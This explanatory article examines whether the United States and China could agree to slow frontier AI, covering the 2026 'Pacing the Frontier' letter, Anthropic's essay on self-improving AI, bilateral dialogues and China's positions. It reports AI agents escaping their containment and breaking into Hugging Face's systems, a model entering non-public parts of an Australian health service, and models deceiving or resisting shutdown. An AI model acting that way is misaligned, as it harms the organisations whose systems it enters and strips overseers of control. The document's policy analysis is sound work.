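# Can the United States and China agree to slow AI, and does assuming they cannot make it so?

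## What would a US-China slowdown of AI mean, and who is asking for one?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and in 2026 a public argument began over whether the two countries could agree to build them more slowly. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development, in case they are ever needed. Six weeks later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the standard reply: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

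The employees wanted tools for a future slowdown, while Bessent was ruling out one now. But his reason is a prediction about China, and if that prediction also holds in the future, the tools would be of little use.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. That work depends on compute, the computing power (mainly specialised chips in data centres) that companies use to train and run models. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier development. A pause is stricter, because frontier capability stops rising for a set time or until some condition is met. Since July 2026, many people in the industry have preferred the term "pacing", which means deliberately controlling the speed of development across companies and countries.

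The people asking for a slowdown worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that nobody had reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. It also reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had met its own goal of an "automated research intern".

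Faster research is a concern because today's models sometimes act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's essay describes how these faults could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build further models. This could end in loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. That would be worse if the system were a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Anthropic did not treat loss of control as the most likely outcome and thought the evidence pointed to a middle path, in which AI does most of the research work while humans still choose the directions and judge the results.

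### Four demands that people often confuse

The mildest demand is that governments and companies prepare for a slowdown without starting one yet. They would develop ways to check on one another, agree on what should trigger a slowdown, and work out who decides when it ends.

A temporary pause is different because companies would have to stop increasing capability for some months. Some proposals tie the pause to a test result instead of a date. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes a general moratorium, which stops everyone regardless of what their models can do, from an evaluation-based pause, which begins when tests find a dangerous ability. It also cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample was small, and the result does not show that experts would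 support an unconditional pause.

Other people want to cap training or research, for example by limiting the compute in a single training run or restricting certain kinds of research. Development continues within these limits, which can stay in place for years. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, largely takes this approach.

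The most demanding version is a ban that lasts until someone shows the technology is safe. When a pause runs out, work resumes unless someone objects, but this kind of ban puts the burden of proof on the technology's advocates.

Readers and journalists easily confuse a request to prepare for a possible slowdown with a call for one. Anthropic's June essay favoured having the "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, which is a request for preparation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, a report for Fortune, presented it as a call for a global pause. The difference matters for relations with China because a pause or a cap requires each side to check that the other isn't cheating, whereas two governments can do much of the preparatory work, such as research on monitoring, before either trusts the other at all. "The Chinese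 won't pause" is therefore an objection to calls for a pause or a cap, and only indirectly to requests for preparation.

### Why these two countries, and why not one alone

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in July that the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with" for coordination, rather than a global scheme, and that countries that follow their lead could join them. The practical case for starting with these two is that fewer parties would have to agree, and an agreement that excluded either one would leave a leading competitor free to carry on.

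The gap between them is also narrow. In April 2026 Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). That estimate, if right, helps explain why slowing alone looks so risky in Washington. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies kept up their speed, the lead would be gone within six months. This rough calculation assumes that Chinese developers would advance just as fast with no American frontier to learn from, which is doubtful. Still, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the fear of falling behind among both policymakers and the labs themselves.

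A single company faces a similar problem inside its own country. Anthropic wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly "change who the front-runner is". If the least cautious companies caught up, everyone might end up less safe.

David Sacks, the investor who formerly led AI policy in President Trump's White House, dismissed this reasoning. If the labs find their unreleased models frightening, he wrote in September, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also reports that he suspected the labs of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. Sacks is right that a company can stop its own training whenever it likes, and OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier work during the summer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,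 as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace". Slowing down alone gives a company time to repair its own systems, but gives nobody more time to prepare for what its competitors build, so Pachocki also asked governments to make international coordination a top priority.

### From the 2023 pause letter to the summer of 2026

The first of these appeals to draw wide attention came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The letter, whose signers included Elon Musk, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The text, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, objected partly to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The labs carried on, and the overview *What open letters have been written about AI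 safety?* records that later systems became substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4.

In October 2025 the same institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures of the left and right. The institute's own polling found 64% support for the position and 5% for the status quo. Neither letter came from the companies doing the work, and neither explained how an American signatory could know what a Chinese laboratory was doing.

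Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who worked there, wrote it and drew much of their evidence from inside the company. In one regular test, a Claude model is given the code for training a small AI model and asked to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.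 Anthropic also warned that the large speedups in the first test are weak evidence about the speed of real training.

Based on this evidence, Anthropic set out what a credible pause would require. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would have to decide in advance what starts and ends the pause and who settles disputes. Anthropic added that, if such arrangements existed, it expected to slow down or pause, provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. "Expected" is weaker than a promise, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Still, a leading AI developer was saying that its behaviour depends on what it can learn about its competitors' behaviour.

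### "Pacing the Frontier"

The mood changed in July, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that before the break-in he would have called it premature to force the labs to slow down. Afterwards he thought that OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe problems, and that its competitors should check whether they needed to do the same.

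"Pacing the Frontier", a statement of only a few sentences, appeared on 28 July, within days of the news. Its signatories warn that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say that society may need the option to gain time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

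The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, and by the next day there were more than 1,200. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. So did Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

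Andrew Trask, whose tally Mowshowitz quoted, compared the signatures with the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are a poor measure of opinion among researchers, because the staff totals are approximate and include people who do no research. They do show that support was strongest at Anthropic, whose staff supplied nearly half of all signatures, and among senior people, who signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues.

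OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that it supported the statement and that its own research on recursive self-improvement had pointed to the same need.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, propose a particular intervention, or set a threshold for using the tools. They did not mention China either, although it is hard to see what an "international effort" to pace the frontier would amount to without it. Because the text left these points open, people with quite different aims could sign it, as The Decoder also noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must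 coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll could imagine the world soon wanting a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A third OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

Nate Soares of MIRI was glad that the statement existed but thought it understated the danger nearly everywhere. The statement opens by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because a reader could take it to mean today's security breaches while a signatory meant the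 end of human control. He also doubted that security measures and oversight would help much once self-improvement was under way. He would have written plainly that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording, arguing that many people would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop". He is probably right, given how far apart the signatories' views were. But from this wording, officials can learn only that a thousand insiders are worried, and they would need to know how worried before offering China anything in return.

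Some of the signatories soon became more direct. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of its models (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times). He wanted common safety standards among democratic governments and negotiations with authoritarian powers, including China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all said they agreed. Earlier that month, the state lawmakers behind three American AI safety laws had called on the labs to pace development together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). By the autumn, President Trump was refusing the slowdown that the heads of several competing labs were asking for.

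### Two questions, and three meanings of "infeasible"

One question is whether the American and Chinese governments could agree to slow frontier AI and keep to the agreement, given what each wants, what each could check and what rival powers have managed in the past. The other is whether planning on the assumption that they cannot makes an agreement less likely. A belief is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes it true when it could otherwise have been false. If no agreement was ever possible, Bessent's view is correct, and acting on it has not prevented one.

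People who call an agreement infeasible may mean that nobody could check it. Anthropic takes this difficulty seriously and notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Changing one's mind about China does not make a hidden data centre easier to find. But expectations do affect verification over time, because governments that see no prospect of an agreement have little reason to fund the research that would make one checkable.

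An agreement may also be infeasible because it goes against one side's interests. A government might prefer racing to a mutual slowdown even if it were certain that the other side would comply. Reassurance would not change its mind, but a different view of the risks or of what it would gain by winning could. Another government might gladly slow down if its rival did, and race only because it expects the rival to race. In that case, the expectation itself is part of what makes racing the sensible choice.

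Or people may mean only that an agreement is politically unlikely at present. This is the sense most open to influence, and such opinions can change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote a proposal called Plan A, became more hopeful about the world's choices largely because of the July statement. Mowshowitz said his own hope had risen partly because he had learned that so many people would sign.

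Bessent's remark could have more than one of these meanings. He may believe that Beijing prefers to race whatever Washington does, a claim that evidence about Chinese aims could support or undermine. Or he may believe that Beijing will not stop while the United States keeps going, in which case the American refusal to pause is one reason for China's refusal.

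## What have the two governments agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China have jointly published no more than a page of text on AI. They have promised to discuss its risks, warn each other of serious incidents, and keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have published no commitment on how fast either country may develop frontier AI.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

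Formal talks began under President Biden. He and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their officials would meet to discuss AI, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Staff from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a senior diplomat from the foreign ministry led the Chinese one.

The Americans had come to discuss risks, including China's misuse of AI, and had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology restrictions. The Chinese delegation protested against those restrictions and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Each government then published its own short account of the meeting. Neither announced an agreement, and no second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025. The Americans' refusal to discuss China's chief grievance probably explains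 much of this, and the American election that autumn probably contributed.

Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already taken that position in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. Neither country gave up much, since neither was known to want a machine to control its nuclear weapons, and the statement included no definitions or means of checking compliance. Still, China accepted a specific rule about AI while its dispute with the United States over chips continued.

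### From Beijing to the trade talks

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to go there in nine years. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May presented the results mainly as deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

The summit created new boards to manage trade and investment, but these seemed to leave AI out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes the boards as a "management device" that kept AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful, and wrote that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

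By July the two governments were planning separate talks on AI. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda when Xi came to Washington. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators suspected the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the advantage.

The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, which the United States hosted shortly before Xi's visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, who confirmed the session but did not describe what anyone said. It was the first AI dialogue within the trade talks, although the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva.

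Including AI in the trade talks puts it before negotiators who meet often and, on the American side, answer to Bessent, the treasury secretary, who has influence with the president. But it also ties AI to tariffs, farm goods and rare earths, so a breakdown over any of these could end the AI talks too. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva meeting, which carried less of that risk but also had less momentum.

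### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese account, in which he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had concentrated on creating a channel for reporting incidents. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position as well. *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (Political Wire, 2026) reproduces his post.

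Afterwards each government published its own list of results. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese passages on AI side by side, and they match closely except in vocabulary.

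| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Announced | Not mentioned |
| Limit on the pace of development | None | None |

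Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", which his administration uses for AI in general. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to adopt his term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also noted, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The name of the American forum therefore does not show that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense.

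According to the Chinese list, the two militaries would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This is separate from the AI channel, but the governments intended both to stop an accident from turning into a confrontation.

### The November round and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. China's published summary contained none of these items, so they show what Washington hoped to discuss and may not have been a joint agenda.

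A week later, neither government had announced a separate date for the round, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nor had either said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what kind of incident would require an alert, or what the country receiving one should do next.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The article does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, and neither does AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent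 says* (2026), which reports Bessent's remarks after the trip. It is unclear from these accounts whether the November round took place and, if it did, what came of it.

That day, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology. The two positions are compatible, since a president can reject worldwide rules and still accept a few bilateral ones. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, and Trump did not name one.

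The most substantial news came the next day, when Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. If so, they extended the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how far, because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and a rule about major actions would not cover most battlefield uses of AI. Xinhua's account contains no such agreement, only Xi's general remark about human control. Both governments recorded the nuclear statement in 2024, but Beijing has not recorded this wider agreement, which so far rests on one American official's description of a private conversation.

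None of this eased the competition. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said in the CNBC interview that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who thought progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips. He suggested that the two sides might start with something easy in order to build trust.

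Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting this year. They still have to settle the planned tariff cuts and decide what follows the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, so AI will get only part of their attention.

### What a warning channel can do

Some observers have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. It is meant for cases in which one country's AI system does damage that the other could mistake for an attack. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

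If a model from an American company got into a Chinese government network in the same way during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese officials might have only hours to decide whether it was a failed experiment or a cyberattack. A quick warning with the company's name, the systems affected and the steps under way to stop the model could persuade them not to retaliate.

For this to work, the US government would first have to learn of the incident from the company. It would then have to admit the fault to a rival, and perhaps reveal a weakness the rival could exploit. Beijing would have to believe the message, even though an attacker would have good reason to send the same one. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without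 these, he warned, either could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Even a channel that worked perfectly would not slow AI development. A government could report every incident within the hour and still double its training compute each year. Governments would also use the channel only after something had gone wrong, and a loss of control over a very capable system might leave no time to respond.

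The channel could still help prepare for a slowdown. To run it, officials on both sides would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and a pause triggered by dangerous model behaviour would need a similar definition. Each side would also learn whether the other reports honestly when the truth is embarrassing. Exchanges on testing could help in a similar way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress.

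Small steps like these sometimes come before larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. But the Cuban missile crisis had pushed them towards both, so the hotline may not have led to the treaty. The history of American and Chinese channels is less encouraging. China suspended several military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. It did not agree to restore them until November 2023. An AI channel could be cut off in the same way, during the kind of crisis it is meant to contain.

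Small steps can also replace larger ones if leaders use them to show that they have dealt with a problem. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This may be an example, though there is no sign that he would have accepted stricter limits without the alert system.

### A modest opening or an empty gesture?

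People who see an opening for agreement point more to the new arrangements for regular contact than to the promises. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Regular meetings between officials can continue under the two leaders' successors, even if the leaders' personal warmth does not.

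Sceptics are right that nothing has changed on the pace of development. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI where it was, and the arrangement he reached does that. Two months later, neither government had explained publicly who would answer a call or what would justify making one. The hopeful reading still seems better on accidents, because the two governments had no regular forum on AI in 2025, and by September 2026 they had held a session and agreed on a channel.

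No published account of these meetings records either government proposing a slowdown to the other, so the accounts don't show that China refused one. Bessent's prediction that the Chinese won't pause has not been tested by asking them. Trump said that China also wanted to leave AI as it was, but this was his description of Beijing's position. The Chinese texts call for coordination on safety and human control, and do not address speed.

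## Would China agree to slow down?

China's answer would depend on whether its leaders take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, whether they are racing to build superintelligence first, and whether they would accept limits proposed by a rival. There is fairly good evidence about how they see the danger and mixed evidence about whether they are racing. There is least evidence about whether they would accept limits, the question that matters most for an agreement.

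### Do Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously?

Xi Jinping gave the clearest sign on 17 July 2026, in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that leaders' speeches had tended to leave safety until the end. Lu's explanation is that Beijing could treat the dangers of the most capable models as remote while Chinese models lagged, but can't now that Chinese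 models are close to the frontier.

Xi may not have meant the same thing by "control" as Anthropic does. Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Americans mostly weigh safety against speed, while Chinese officials weigh speed against the Communist Party's command over information, data and social order. The best evidence is a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen described six kinds of AI risk, starting with hostile forces using faked video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more home-grown technology, but did not propose slowing development. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so such statements are easy to misread in translation.

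China's technical officials come closer to sharing the American worry. TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, published a new version of its safety framework in September. It describes a trend towards recursive self-improvement and warns that whether progress "may exceed human anticipation and control demands attention and vigilance". It also covers deception by models and industry reports of models resisting shutdown. But the framework is guidance, which companies may ignore. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* also reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

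So far, China's binding AI rules mostly cover content and child protection. Models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, though the reviews do not cover later changes. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but it adds no new duties. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a new regulation on AI companions that forbids virtual partner services for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. So Beijing is willing to restrict its own AI companies when it cares enough about a danger.

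Several of China's leading scientists go much further than the government in warning about AI. Andrew Yao, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), founded in 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the association's emergence pivotal but expect it to face substantial challenges at home. Lee thinks such experts have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

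Chinese research on the safety of frontier models is growing too. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the number of papers per month rose 60% from June 2025 to April 2026, a figure commentators often mention. It cites the annual report of Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China. Concordia released that report on 14 July, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had counted nearly 15 such papers a month.

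The growth shows that Chinese researchers are interested and that somebody is paying for their work. It is weaker evidence of the government's interest. Companies' practice has also lagged behind the research. Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year. DeepSeek, one of the best known, reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results.

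MIRI has gathered the most hopeful statements in a memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The American lab employees asked for something close to this in July 2026. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos against "reckless competition" between countries and offered to discuss robust rules under the UN.

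But MIRI campaigns for a halt to the race to superintelligence, and it selected these quotations to show that China might join one. A government also gives up little by making such statements. No official statement in the memo offers to limit the capability of Chinese models, and the only person in it who signed a call for a pause is Zeng, a scientist. A government gives up even less when its warning is aimed at a rival. In March 2026, China's defence ministry spoke of "technological runaway" while criticising the American armed forces, according to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI*.

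Still, Xi's speech and the TC260 framework are evidence that Beijing does not see losing control of AI as an American fantasy. Chinese leaders probably consider it a real risk but rank it below unrest at home and economic weakness.

### Is China racing to build superintelligence?

China's official plans do not describe such a race. According to Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, the country's strategy documents do not use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Lu's essay contrasts an American path that concentrates resources on ever stronger models with a Chinese one that spreads AI through the economy. The essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026).

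The government's targets fit this description. Its "AI+" initiative aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of the central bank, said in June that China's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model" but lay in its factories and many possible uses for AI, Asia Times reported. The state planning agency has promised to avoid "disorderly competition" in AI. Fortune (2025) connects that promise to the overcapacity that had troubled the electric vehicle industry, so the agency was worried about wasted money, not dangerous models.

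Chinese companies are nevertheless very close to the frontier. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down*, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that by March the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%. Her article gives the gap in May 2023 as more than 1,300 points, which looks like a mistake. If 39 points is 2.7%, the leading models score only about 1,450 points, so a gap of 1,300 would have put the Chinese model's score near zero. The gap has still narrowed. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Silicon Valley was shocked at how close it was to the American frontier.

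Hajdari comments that a country in this position does not usually agree to slow down. That is plausible, but it depends on how China caught up. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the method. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, they would find it harder to move beyond American models alone, so an American slowdown would slow them as well.

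Chinese developers are also short of compute. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on foreign chips, which companies reach through partners abroad. This weakens the case for seeing China as content to deploy what it has. A government that can't buy enough chips for the largest training runs has good reason to play down their importance, and its plans might change if the chips were available. The heads of two leading developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have begun to discuss AGI in public, though Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, says they stress safety testing and responsible deployment.

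China also wants other countries to use its models, and most of its leading developers release them with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" in his July speech. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China wrote in the DigiChina forum that the popularity of these models gives China a rare chance to make the world dependent on its technology. She also saw pressure against open releases, because frontier models are becoming more expensive to train and more dangerous to give away.

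Open weights are a bigger obstacle to a slowdown than wide deployment. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so an agreement that left out open releases would let dangerous abilities spread even if training stopped. A cap on frontier training would leave most of the "AI+" programme intact, because Chinese factories could keep installing existing models. On paper, China's plans depend less on the next big model than the American companies' plans do.

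China's armed forces would be harder to persuade. Lee found little sign of support for restraint in their published doctrine, and Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, thinks that neither country is likely to make the first concession on military AI. Chinese leaders also fear falling behind. Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing believes this would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's rise.

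The evidence suggests that China is more likely trying to keep up than trying to reach superintelligence first. The two goals are hard to tell apart from Washington because a country pursuing either one would buy every available chip. But a country that mainly wants to avoid being left behind has less reason to continue once the leader stops.

### Would Beijing accept limits?

China wants international rules on AI and wants to help write them. On the day of his July speech, Xi launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding document, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, but no major Western democracy did. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries over five years. The organisation offers its members access to Chinese technology and a greater say in global rules. This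 is weak evidence about whether China would restrain itself, and Schaefer sees the organisation mainly as a way to compete with the United States over who governs AI.

Chinese commentators have been suspicious of rules that come from American companies. On 17 June, less than two weeks after Anthropic published an essay explaining what a credible pause would need, a research team at Fudan University replied with *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The team pointed out that Anthropic had filed to sell shares three days before publishing the essay. It argued that a pause would raise barriers to newcomers and prolong Anthropic's advantage. It also argued that laboratories could train models in secret, and that the technology might pass through several generations before governments finished negotiating. The team added that "no state is inclined to voluntarily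 restrict its capabilities."

American critics raise most of these objections too, and David Sacks had said much the same about Anthropic's motives. The objections come from scholars and do not commit the Chinese government. The July letter from lab employees is even weaker evidence of China's position. Hajdari wrote shortly afterwards that Beijing had "so far shown no sign of wanting to" slow down, but the letter was addressed to Washington and contained no request to China.

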